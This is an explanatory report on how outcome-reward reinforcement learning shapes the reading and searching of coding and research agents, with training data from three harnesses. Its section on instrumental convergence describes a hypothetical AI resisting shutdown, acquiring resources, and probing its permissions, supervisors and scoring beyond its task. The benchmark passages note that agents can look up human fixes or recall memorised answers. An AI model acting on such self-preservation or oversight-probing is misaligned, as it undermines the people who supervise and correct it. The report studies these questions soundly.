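# How Coding and Research Agents Trained by Reinforcement Learning Gather Information

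## What information-gathering actions are and how agents are trained

Coding agents and research agents are programs in which a language model works on a task over many steps. A coding agent starts with a bug report and a copy of the code, and changes the code to fix the bug. A research agent starts with a question and looks for the answer on the web or in a collection of documents. To get the information they need, both kinds of agent open files, search, run commands to see what happens, and sometimes ask the person who gave them the task.

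Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at practice tasks and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. Developers often score only the final result, not the reading and searching that came before it, so it is not obvious how training affects those habits. Whether agents gather more information after training than before is a separate question from whether they gather more than their tasks need. An agent could read twice as many files after training and need all of them, or it could read more than it needs both before and after.

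### Two short trajectories

An agent is a language model that acts in repeated turns through tools such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a file viewer or a search engine. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action, executes it through a tool and observes the result, which informs the next action. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's text, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

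The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompts and tools and manages the history, so it determines the context, which is the text available to the model at a given turn. Some harnesses pass along the full history, while others shorten or rewrite older parts of it (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *LEGO-RL*). The choice of harness affects how many tasks a model solves. Du and colleagues ran one model in three harnesses before training it further, and it solved 64.0%, 62.4% and 57.2% of the same set of tasks.

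One coding example is a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes as a sample task. SymPy's `kernS` function, which turns text into a formula, crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The trajectory below is an invented but plausible way for an agent to fix the bug. It assumes that the person who reported the bug is available.

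| Turn | Action | Result | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search the code for `def kernS` | One match, in `sympify.py` | Searching |
| 2 | Open that part of the file | Only one branch of the code sets `kern` | Reading |
| 3 | Run the example from the bug report | The reported error | Running a diagnostic |
| 4 | Ask the reporter whether other inputs crash | No others known | Asking |
| 5 | Move the line that uses `kern` into the branch that sets it | File saved | Editing |
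| 6 | Run the example again | A correct formula | Running a diagnostic |
| 7 | Run the existing tests for the file | All pass | Running a diagnostic |
| 8 | Report the fix | End of attempt | Answering |

Turns 1 to 4 are information-gathering actions, which the agent takes to learn something rather than to change the code. In the first two, it also finds the files and lines that cause the issue, a step that *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper behind an early harness, calls localization.

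The agent runs the same command in turns 3 and 6, first to see what is wrong and then, after the edit, to check whether the fix worked. The class of an action therefore doesn't determine its purpose, so it helps to separate gathering before the first edit from checking afterwards. The first edit is a rough dividing line, because an agent whose fix fails may go back and read files it has never seen, but a program can find it in a trajectory without guessing at intentions.

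In a research example, also invented, an agent must find the title of a doctoral thesis whose author later ran a lighthouse museum and co-wrote a paper on seabirds in the 1990s. The agent searches for directors of lighthouse museums with a background in biology (searching), then opens one museum's staff page and finds a name (reading). It searches for that name together with "seabirds" and finds a paper from 1994 (searching), opens a PDF list of theses from the university (reading), and gives the title (answering). The agent needs only three tools for this, one to search, one to fetch a page, and one to read a PDF. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a paper on research by several cooperating agents, lists the same three for work on the live web.

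This trajectory has no edit to separate discovery from checking. The second search follows up a lead if the model found the name on the staff page, but the same search checks a guess if the model had already recalled the name from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries drew on something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved text. Such queries can still turn up something new, so their share doesn't directly measure checking, but the result does mean that a count of searches mixes discovery with confirmation.

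### From examples to outcome rewards

Training for agent work often begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example trajectories, such as successful attempts by a stronger model, and adjust the new model so that it becomes more likely to write each token (a word or piece of a word) that the example agent wrote. The model learns information-gathering habits by imitation. If the example agents open four files before editing, it will tend to open about four. The usefulness of those files affects training only through the choice of examples.

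Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts instead. In the setup of Du and colleagues, each task consists of a problem statement, a code repository and a verifier, which is a program that tests the final state of the code. The agent makes eight attempts at each task. The verifier gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, once, at the end. This is an outcome reward. (Some projects add step-level rewards, which score individual actions such as a single search query.)

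The trainer then compares the eight attempts with each other. The group-relative advantage of an attempt is

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where $r$ is the attempt's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Say two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If six succeed, the successes get +0.58 and the failures −1.73. A success on a task that the agent usually fails therefore carries more weight than one on a task it usually solves.

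If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the comparison. Du and colleagues screened tasks by having another model attempt each one four times. In an unfiltered sample, that model failed all four attempts on 72.7% of the tasks and succeeded in all four on 13.4%. They trained only on tasks that it solved one to three times. Even so, with the OpenHands harness, the share of groups with no variation rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last, mostly because the agent had come to succeed in all its attempts at more of the tasks.

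Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. Leaving aside the averaging over length and the limits that keep each update small, the model's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of attempt $i$ in its context. The point to notice is that $A_i$ has no index $t$. One number applies to every model-written token of the attempt: the reasoning, the search in turn 1, the edit in turn 5, the closing message. File contents and test output came from the tools, so the sum leaves them out and they serve only as context. (The main runs in *LEGO-RL* use a variant that compares probabilities over the whole attempt instead of token by token.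 No token gets an advantage of its own there either.) A read that contributed nothing thus shares the advantage of the edit that fixed the bug, and whether this should make agents gather more takes a separate argument.

### What two common benchmarks ask for

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks, each from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python repositories. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. It never sees the tests that decide its score. As OpenAI explains, one group of tests failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it, and another group passed both before and after. The agent's version has to pass both groups. For the SymPy bug, the first group includes a check that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` gives the right formula. In the benchmark, the person who reported the issue isn't available to answer the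 question in turn 4. The reading in turn 2 improves the score only if it helps the agent fix the bug.

What the agent can read depends on who runs the test. The research institute Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that, for its own runs, it removes any repository history dated after the issue, because an agent could otherwise look up the human solution there.

The benchmark has become a worse measure of skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the full set. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human fix introduced and the issue never mentions, so an agent could read the entire repository without finding it. The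 audit also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. A model that remembers the fix needs to read less, which makes the benchmark a less reliable guide to how much an agent needs to read. Much of the research on coding agents' habits still uses it.

BrowseComp serves a similar purpose for research agents, with 1,266 questions that have short answers. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how annotators wrote each question by starting from a known fact and adding conditions until only that fact fitted. They checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that the best models of the time failed, and they made a question harder if another person could answer it within ten minutes. A language model grades the agent's final answer by comparing it with the reference answer. The grade doesn't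 depend on how the agent found the answer, so a correct guess gets the same score as a correct answer found by careful searching.

Models can guess the answers to many BrowseComp questions from memory. Without tools, the best model tested in *LiveBrowseComp* still answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four tries. Because live web results also change from day to day, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, paired 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents so that others can repeat an experiment under the same conditions. The collection includes human-checked evidence for each question.

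### What the usual counts miss

Studies of agents' habits mostly report some mix of turns, tool calls, distinct files read, generated tokens and total tokens. The SymPy trajectory has eight turns (the question, six tool calls and the closing message) and one file read. Any of these counts can go up without the agent gathering more information.

The number of turns can grow without any change in what the agent looked at before its first edit. If that edit fails and the agent needs two more rounds of editing and rerunning the example, the trajectory grows from eight turns to twelve.

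The number of tool calls depends on how the harness packages actions. An agent with a shell can chain the commands of turns 1 to 3 into a single call once it knows the file name, while a later version of the same agent that issues them separately makes three calls to get the same information. According to the overview in *SWE-MILE* (2026), SWE-agent has specialised interfaces for searching, viewing, editing and testing, while the smaller mini-SWE-agent offers only a shell. Agents can also switch tools during training. In the OpenHands run of Du and colleagues, the file viewer's share of all calls rose from 14.5% to 24.6%, while the share for file inspection through the shell fell from 20.1% to 9.7%. Their combined share barely changed, from 34.6% to 34.3%, so the greater use of the file viewer does not show an increase in reading.

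A further problem with search calls is that how much they retrieve depends on the search engine. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 an older keyword-based engine and then a stronger one. It made 23.2 searches per question with the first and 21.7 with the second, yet the share of the evidence documents it retrieved rose from 62% to 79%. In their standard setup, each search also returns the opening text of five documents, so a search call includes some reading.

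Counting distinct files is a better measure, but it ignores timing and repetition. If the agent opens SymPy's test file after the edit to add a new test, its count rises from one to two, but opening `sympify.py` five times adds nothing after the first. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared repeated runs of the same agents on the same tasks and found that repeated views of the same file rose sharply in the more expensive runs. The count may also miss a search that prints matching lines from twenty files. To account for timing, Du and colleagues count files explored before the first edit separately from rereads of a file the agent has edited.

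The number of generated tokens, meaning the tokens the model itself writes, is a poor measure of how much information an agent gathers. The agent can open a 5,000-line file with one short command, but a long explanation or a new test script takes hundreds of tokens or more and may gather nothing. Training papers often report "response length" instead, and it isn't always clear whether that includes the tools' output. Du and colleagues, for example, don't define the response length they report.

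Total tokens also include everything the model takes in, which makes them the count least closely tied to information gathering. In the runs that Bai and colleagues studied, the harness sent the full history back to the model at every round, and input tokens made up most of the cost. Epoch AI notes that usage under such a harness grows with the square of the number of calls. Suppose the SymPy attempt begins with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000. Over eight turns the model takes in 44,000 tokens. Three more turns of testing after the edit raise the total to 77,000, an increase of 75%, even though the agent did no extra reading before the edit. The order of actions also matters. In the eight-turn run, a 10,000-token file that the agent opens in turn 2 passes through the model six more times, while the same file opened in turn 7 passes through once. Totals also vary by chance.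 Across four runs of the same model on the same task, the highest total was typically about twice the lowest.

The number of reads, searches and diagnostics before the first edit is therefore better evidence of whether information gathering has grown. It doesn't show whether the agent gathered too much, because it doesn't measure whether a given action, such as the question in turn 4, was useful. Judging that requires knowing what information the task needed. Human annotators can, for example, mark the code that is necessary and sufficient to solve the task, which is called the gold context.

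## Why outcome rewards might increase information gathering

Annotators can judge a finished trajectory against a list of the code that the task requires, such as the gold context. An agent in the middle of a task doesn't have this list, so it has to decide whether to open another file by estimating how the contents might change what it does. The value of information, a measure from decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty), is the expected gain in success from learning something before choosing an action.

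### What a read is worth

Suppose a bug is in one of two files, the parser or the printer. From the bug report, the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the parser and 0.3 to the printer. It can submit only one fix, which works with probability 0.9 in the right file and never works in the wrong one. If the agent reads nothing more, its best choice is to edit the parser, which succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If one read shows which file has the bug, the agent can edit that file, and its probability of success rises by 0.27 to 0.90.

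The agent could then open a third file that cannot change which file it edits or how it writes the fix. Its chance of success stays at 0.90, so this read is worth nothing, even if it makes the agent more confident.

Most reads leave some doubt, and they help only if the result can change what the agent does. A diagnostic that points to the right file 80% of the time raises the probability of success by 0.09, to 0.72. One that is right 60% of the time does not raise it at all, because even when it points to the printer, the probability that the bug is in the parser falls only from 0.70 to 0.61, and the agent should still edit the parser.

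The values of separate reads also aren't additive. For example, two independent diagnostics that are each right 65% of the time may have no value individually. Together they are worth about 0.04, because the agent should switch to the printer if both point to it. An annotator who judged each diagnostic separately would call both needless.

None of these values is negative. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that for an ideal agent none can be, in a three-page note that Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through step by step. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. (Frank Ramsey and L. J. Savage had proved similar results earlier, and Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.)

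Write $h$ for a possible cause of the bug, $a$ for an action such as editing the parser, $o$ for a possible result of the read, and $u(a,h)$ for the chance that the action succeeds if that is the cause. The value of the read is

$$V = \sum_o \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,P(o \mid h)\,u(a,h) \;-\; \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,u(a,h)$$

The second term is the best the agent can do with a single action chosen in advance. In the first term, the agent can choose a different action for each result. It could also ignore the result and take that same single action, so the first term can't be smaller than the second. The two are equal if one action is best whatever the read turns up. This guarantee applies only to the average over possible results, and the diagnostic that is right 80% of the time still sends the agent to the wrong file one time in five.

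### Why the proof does not cover a language model

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. In the proof, gathering information takes no time or other resources, and the agent updates its probabilities exactly as probability theory requires, then takes the action with the highest expected value. Gathering information must also leave the situation unchanged, which rules out, for example, a diagnostic command that wipes the database the agent is trying to repair.

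*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to agents who are unsure what they have observed, provided that they revise their probabilities by a rule suited to uncertain evidence. A noisy diagnostic can therefore be useless to an ideal agent, but it can't be harmful on average.

A language model with a limited context does not meet the conditions about cost and revising probabilities. Each read uses a turn and some of the context. Once the context is full, further reading can push out older text, possibly including the line that showed which file caused the problem.

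The model may also draw the wrong conclusion from what it reads. Suppose the third file in the example contains an outdated comment blaming the other file, which leads the model to switch to the wrong file in 5% of attempts. Success then falls from 0.90 to 0.855. An ideal agent would have given the comment as little weight as it deserved.

Torsell describes an objection to Good's proof that matters more for language models than it did for Good. The proof gives a reason to collect new evidence, but Ayer had asked about using the evidence one already has. Good replied that checking one's own records is an observation too, so the proof covers it as long as checking takes almost no time or effort. A language model's record is its context, and a model that read a file twenty turns ago may not take it into account now.

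### How training credits a read

In the example, an agent that makes the decisive read succeeds more often, so outcome rewards can reinforce that read without anyone calculating the value of information. Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds four times. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

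For a single yes-or-no choice, such as whether to open a certain file at a certain point, training raises or lowers the probability of opening the file according to the sum of the advantages of the attempts that opened it. The attempts that didn't open it need no separate term because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all four successes and one of the failures contain the decisive read, the sum is 4 − 1 = +3, so the read becomes more likely.

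Suppose one of the successful attempts also opened the project's licence file, which had nothing to do with the bug. That needless read gets the same +1 as the decisive one. Its total credit depends on how many successful and failed attempts opened the file. If two successes and two failures did, the credits cancel (2 − 2 = 0). If three successes and one failure did, the total is 3 − 1 = +2, and training makes a useless action more likely.

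For a large group of attempts, the average push per attempt is

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(p_1 - p_0)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of attempts that make the read, $p_1$ is the success rate with the read, $p_0$ is the success rate without it, and $p$ is the overall success rate. (The numerator is the covariance between making the read and succeeding, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the reward.) All the attempts are at the same task, so the comparison isn't distorted by agents reading more on harder tasks.

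The direction in which training pushes the agent depends only on whether $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$. Both are the agent's current success rates. In the two-file example, an ideal agent would gain 0.27 from the decisive read. An agent that uses what it read in only a third of attempts gains 0.09, and training responds to that smaller gain.

### When gathering grows, levels off, drifts or collapses

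Outcome rewards should increase information gathering if the agent often skips reads that would help it and makes reasonable use of the reads it does make. In the two-file example, if half of the attempts make the decisive read, the push toward making it is about 0.16 per attempt. The increase is in useful reads, because outcome rewards alone don't systematically encourage reads that don't affect success.

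The push weakens as the read becomes common, because fewer attempts without it remain for comparison. When 95% of attempts include the decisive read, the push falls to about 0.04. Gathering also levels off once the agent solves a task in every attempt, since all the advantages are then zero. It can even decline harmlessly if the agent repeats the same practice tasks and begins to remember the fixes, because $p_0$ then rises and the reads no longer make a difference.

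Outcome rewards, by contrast, make needless reads neither more nor less frequent on average, so an agent that learned from its example trajectories to open the licence file can keep doing so throughout training. An agent can therefore continue to read more than it needs to even if training has not increased its reading. Chance can also change how often it opens the file. If four of the eight attempts, chosen at random, open the licence file and four succeed, the credit cancels exactly in only 51% of groups. In the other groups, training makes the habit slightly stronger or weaker, with equal probability, and over many updates these changes can add up.

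Drift can favour more reading if the agent makes several reads in one decision. Suppose a search returns five files, only one of which is needed, and the agent decides to open them all. That decision raises the success rate, so training makes the agent more likely to repeat it. The agent could learn to skip the other four files only from attempts that open the needed file alone, but without a penalty for reading, those attempts succeed no more often than attempts that open all five.

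Limits on turns and context discourage reads that help less than the work they displace. The SymPy trajectory had eight turns. Suppose the limit is eleven, one fix in ten fails, and half of the failed fixes could be repaired with one more edit and one more test run. One extra read still leaves the two turns needed for the repair. A second extra read leaves only one, which lowers the expected success rate by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If that read improves the chance of success by less than 0.05, it lowers success overall, and training discourages it. With a limit of fifty turns, the same read would still leave room for the repair. Developers can also discourage searches directly by reducing the reward each time the agent searches.

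Penalizing reads can also eliminate ones that the agent needs. If the decisive read carries a penalty of 0.02 and the agent uses what it learns in only 5% of attempts, the read adds about 0.014 to the reward on average, which is less than the penalty. Training then makes the read rarer, even though an agent that used it properly would gain 0.27. This is hard to reverse because once the read appears in only 5% of attempts, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts don't contain it, and training can't compare attempts with and without it in those groups. The agent also gets less practice using the information, and that practice would have made the read worthwhile.

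Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, analyse this trap mathematically. They divide an agent's behaviour into action selection, which determines what the agent observes, and belief tracking, which determines how it interprets those observations. They measure action selection by how much more probability an ideal reasoner would give to the true answer after seeing the results of the agent's actions. They measure belief tracking by adding up the shifts in the agent's own beliefs towards the true answer, leaving out shifts away from it. When both measures are low, the agent is in what they call the self-locking regime. Under the assumptions of their theorem, outcome rewards in this regime give both abilities too weak a training signal for the agent to escape it.

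They also tested part of the mechanism by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on two kinds of task. In one, the agent infers a user's hidden preferences by asking for comparisons between items. In the other, it questions a simulated patient and chooses an answer to a medical question. They then kept the agent's questions fixed and replaced its handling of the answers with hand-written rules or a stronger model. After the replacement, the informativeness of the questions correlated much more strongly with reward. The reward had not reflected how useful the questions were because the agent used the answers poorly. During training, reward rose while the informativeness of the questions stalled or fell.

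This is good evidence for the link between using information and getting credit for it, but it comes from tasks where an agent can score fairly well by guessing. A coding agent editing an unfamiliar repository will rarely pass the tests without reading, so its $p_0$ is close to zero and even clumsy reading gets credit. Research agents can answer many questions from memory, so their $p_0$ is higher and clumsy searching is less likely to get credit.

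### Information as a means to almost any goal

The analysis so far concerns particular reads on practice tasks. A different argument, older than today's language-model agents, leads to the broader prediction that capable agents will seek information whatever their goal is.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will share certain drives, which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power and energy, because they would help it play better. Neither reason is specific to chess. Omohundro came closest to discussing information gathering in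 the talk when he claimed that a system able to rewrite its own code would first want to understand itself in detail, because a mistake could damage everything it does afterwards.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom expected agents to value "many kinds of information" as a means, since better information usually leads to better decisions. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people do things such as filing tax returns for good instrumental reasons without having a drive to do them.

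Bostrom's exceptions matter as much here as his thesis. Information that will never affect a decision has no instrumental value. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. If information takes time or effort to acquire, or uses storage and processing, an agent may prefer to have less of it. Some agents may also have goals that involve not knowing certain facts, and ignorance may help others keep a commitment or make a better impression. The most relevant exception for a coding agent is the time, effort and space that information requires, because the agent always works with limited turns and a finite context.

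With its exceptions included, the argument is consistent with the value-of-information calculation. It implies that agents will gather information where it helps, and it gives no general reason to expect needless reads. Bostrom describes only one way that gathering could become excessive, and it depends on there being no penalty for extra checks. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could finish, count them, and then keep testing whether it had counted correctly. Each test adds less than the one before, but an agent with nothing better to do has a reason to continue for even a tiny gain. A coding agent is in a similar position after its first successful test run if it has forty turns left and no penalty for using them. Any increase of this kind would appear mainly after the edit, as repeated checking.

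The thesis covers more kinds of information than the two-file example does. An agent with goals beyond the current task could have a reason to learn about its permissions, the people supervising it or how its work is scored, even if the bug has nothing to do with them. Bostrom was writing mostly about hypothetical agents far more intelligent than people, and he expected agents to recognise such reasons more reliably as they became more intelligent. How far the thesis applies to a coding agent depends on whether the agent chooses actions by considering their consequences for some lasting goal.

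### Useful habits without a plan

The training formula does not require that kind of planning. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and that people who picture a trained agent as pursuing reward misunderstand this. In his example, someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish in front of it and then grabbing it, even if the robot never thinks about the button.

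A coding agent could pick up information-gathering habits in the same way. If its attempts succeeded more often when it opened the failing test before editing, training makes it more likely to do so on similar bug reports. The agent doesn't have to estimate how useful the test file will be, or want information for any further purpose. On this account, reading increases for exactly as long as the covariance in the formula stays positive, and the increase is not evidence about the agent's goals.

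Turner limits the claim to a family of training methods in which the agent learns directly from its rewarded attempts. The group-relative method belongs to that family. He also noted that he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. This is a large gap here, because a language model has already been trained on many descriptions of people planning an investigation before acting, so reinforcement learning can strengthen planning that is present from the start. A commenter on the essay replied that training searches for whatever behaviour earns a lot of reward. If agents that work out which information they need do better than agents with a fixed routine, training should come to favour working it out.

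The two accounts are partly compatible. Turner expects capable agents to plan towards things that coincided with reward in training, such as rubbish being put away, and he uses instrumental convergence to explain why such an agent might avoid tampering with its own reward. But his argument implies that we need separate evidence that an agent rewarded for success in training now wants success, and that wanting success leads it to want information.

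### Telling a skill from a habit or a drive

An agent that reads more after training may have acquired a context-sensitive skill, a fixed habit or a general drive. An agent with the skill gathers information when it is likely to improve its choice, and stops when it isn't. An agent with the habit responds to certain cues with certain reads, whether or not they are useful. An agent with the drive seeks information across many tasks and goals, including information that the current task doesn't need. All three could produce the same number of reads on the training tasks, but they lead to different behaviour when the situation changes.

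| Change | Skill | Habit | Drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt already contains the fact the agent would look up | Skips the read | Makes the read anyway | Skips it, but may look for other information |
| The prompt announces a cost for each read | Drops the reads of least value first | Reads as before until retrained | Drops some reads, but pays for information with uses beyond the task |
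| The usual tools are gone and others do the same job | Finds another way to get what it needs | Reads less, or tries the old commands | Finds another way |
| Information unrelated to the task is within easy reach | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone unless it resembles a familiar cue | Often opens it |

Varying the bug report in the two-file example gives a finer test of skill. If the report names the parser and the agent's probability that the bug is there rises from 0.70 to 0.98, the decisive read is worth only 0.018 instead of 0.27. With a penalty of 0.02 per read, a skilled agent makes the read for the vague report and skips it for the precise one, while an agent with a fixed habit either makes the read in both cases or skips it in both.

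Real agents may mix all three, and on familiar tasks a detailed enough set of habits is hard to distinguish from a skill. For example, if training included many precise bug reports, the agent may have a second habit for those. Unfamiliar tasks are therefore better than the ones it trained on for telling habits from skill.

A drive to gather information is the hardest to establish, because an agent can open an irrelevant file while trying to do its task, simply by misjudging what the task needs. The evidence would be better if an agent had good reason to regard some information as irrelevant to its task, sought it anyway even when that slowed or hurt its work, and did so under several unrelated goals. Attributing the drive to outcome rewards would also require running the same tests on the model before it was trained with them, since it may have picked up the tendency from its example trajectories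 or its pretraining text.

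## Training records of software agents

If a coding agent at first skips useful reads, outcome rewards should lead it to read more. Du and colleagues recorded enough of their training runs to show whether reading increased. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a freely available model, on 2,699 coding tasks, once in each of three harnesses (OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode). The reward was the pass-or-fail score described earlier, with no penalty for reading or extra turns. Each run went through the tasks three times, in 126 training steps. During training, the team tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, whose repositories don't appear in the training tasks.

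### More files before the first edit

For the OpenHands run, Du and colleagues compared 420 trajectories from the start of training with 420 from the end. They classified the agent's actions with fixed rules rather than with another model.

| Behaviour | Start | End | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files explored before the first edit (average) | 3.45 | 6.92 | Before the edit |
| Attempts that reproduce the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% | Before the edit |
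| Attempts that run the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% | Either |
| Attempts that reread a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% | After the edit |

The agent explored twice as many files before its first edit, which is good evidence that it gathered more information. Even at the end of training, about nine in ten attempts did not run the failing example first, the step taken in turn 3 of the SymPy trajectory, so the increase in diagnosis came mainly from reading.

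Rereading an edited file is a form of checking, and by the end of training almost every attempt included it. Running the test suite is probably mostly checking too, although the figure doesn't separate tests run before the edit from tests run after it. Each percentage is the share of attempts that included an action at least once, so an attempt that ran the tests ten times counts the same as one that ran them once.

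Each sample is smaller than a single training step, which used 512 attempts (eight at each of 64 tasks), and may cover only 50 to 60 tasks. Some of the difference between the start and end of the run could come from the samples containing different tasks. The run also started new attempts without waiting for slow ones to finish, so if the first sample contains the first 420 attempts to finish, it over-represents short ones.

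The validation tasks stayed the same throughout training, and the number of turns with a tool call on those tasks rose from 69.9 to 106.7 per attempt. A change of tasks therefore can't be the whole reason that attempts became longer. The file count, however, comes only from the training attempts.

### How much of the growth was reading

Over the OpenHands run, the average training attempt grew from 46.6 to 83.1 turns, and the average turn grew from about 933 to 1,093 tokens. Together these changes more than doubled the average response length, from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens. Most of the increase came from the added turns.

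Reading new files before the first edit probably accounts for less than half of the additional turns. The agent explored about 3.5 more files and took 36.5 more turns. Even if it needed three turns to find and open each extra file, that would be about ten turns, less than a third of the increase.

The mix of tools gives another rough estimate. File inspection stayed at about 34% of all calls, so if each turn contains about one call, inspection calls rose from about 16 to 28 per attempt. Some of the 12 additional calls opened new files before the edit. The others could have read further pages of the same file, reread files after an edit, or opened new files after the agent's fix failed.

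The agent also wrote more reasoning. On a fixed set of 120 validation tasks, the share of its output outside tool calls rose from 22% to 39%. Part of the growth in response length is therefore reasoning and doesn't show that the agent looked up more information.

Attempts grew much less under Claude Code than under OpenHands, even though both runs used the same starting model, tasks and context limit. The average response grew by 24%, from 41,000 to 51,000 tokens, compared with 109% under OpenHands. The number of turns with a tool call rose by 21% on the validation tasks, from 63.6 to 76.9, compared with 53% under OpenHands. It isn't clear whether the agent read more under Claude Code. The share of calls that used Claude Code's file tools fell from 37.8% to 32.0%, but this category seems to include edits as well as reads.

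The Claude Code agent nevertheless improved almost as much, with a best validation score 5.8 percentage points above its starting score, compared with 6.4 points under OpenHands. OpenCode had the largest improvement, 9.4 points, with less growth in response length than OpenHands. These are single runs, and each figure uses the run's best score, so small differences between them aren't reliable. Still, much of the growth in response length under OpenHands seems to have been unnecessary for the improvement.

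Changing the harness can alter the number of turns this much without any training. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that removing a harness's planning feature raised the median attempt from 74 to 108 turns for one large model and from 53 to 68 for another. For a smaller model, the median fell to 5 turns, and more than two-thirds of its attempts ended without an edit. Turn counts from different harnesses are therefore a poor basis for comparing training methods. Du and colleagues kept the harness fixed within each run, so this problem doesn't affect their comparisons of the start and end of training.

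### Whether the extra reading helped

If the additional reading was useful, the agent should find the right file more often. The OpenHands run had 26 validation rounds, and in each one the agent attempted the same 500 tasks once. Du and colleagues sorted the attempts in the first and last rounds by how far each one got.

| Outcome | First round | Last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved the task | 319 (63.8%) | 343 (68.6%) |
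| Edited the right file but didn't fix the issue | 131 (26.2%) | 109 (21.8%) |
| Edited the wrong file | 32 (6.4%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| Ran out of budget in a repeated pattern | 8 (1.6%) | 27 (5.4%) |
| Made no edit | 8 (1.6%) | 4 (0.8%) |
| Environment or test failure | 2 (0.4%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The number of attempts in which the agent edited the wrong file fell by half, as we would expect if it had examined more files before choosing one. The change is larger than chance would usually produce between two rounds of 500 attempts. But the agent could also have become better at choosing a file from the same information, or started editing more files per attempt and so reached the right one more often.

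Better localization could have added only a little to the score, because the agent already edited the right file on most tasks. Wrong-file edits fell by 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, and some of those tasks may have failed in another way instead of being solved. Extra reading could also help an agent write a better fix once it has found the right file, for example by showing which other functions depend on the code. Incorrect fixes in the right file fell by 22 tasks, but more testing after the edit could also explain this.

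In the OpenHands run, the number of attempts that ran out of budget while the agent was repeating itself rose from 8 to 27, the clearest sign in that run of activity beyond what the task needed. This is weaker evidence than the fall in wrong-file edits because, under the rules, this kind of failure is inferred from repetition, while the choice of file is taken directly from the agent's actions. The category also combines repeated reading with repeated editing and testing, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the agent read too much.

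At the end of training, the average attempt made tool calls in 106.7 of the 200 turns allowed in validation. In training, an attempt that reached the turn or token limit kept its test result, so wasting turns could still make an attempt fail. The trainer discarded attempts that exceeded the time limit, so they had no direct effect on what the agent learned. With so many turns to spare, outcome rewards do little to discourage needless reads.

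### What a single run can show

Each of the three main runs happened only once, because training at this scale is expensive. In the OpenHands run, the agent explored more files as it learned to solve more tasks. This run doesn't show how much the result would vary if Du and colleagues repeated the training with different random choices, or whether the agent read more because reading led to success.

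The way the trainer averages over length could also have affected reading. In this method, the push on each token is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

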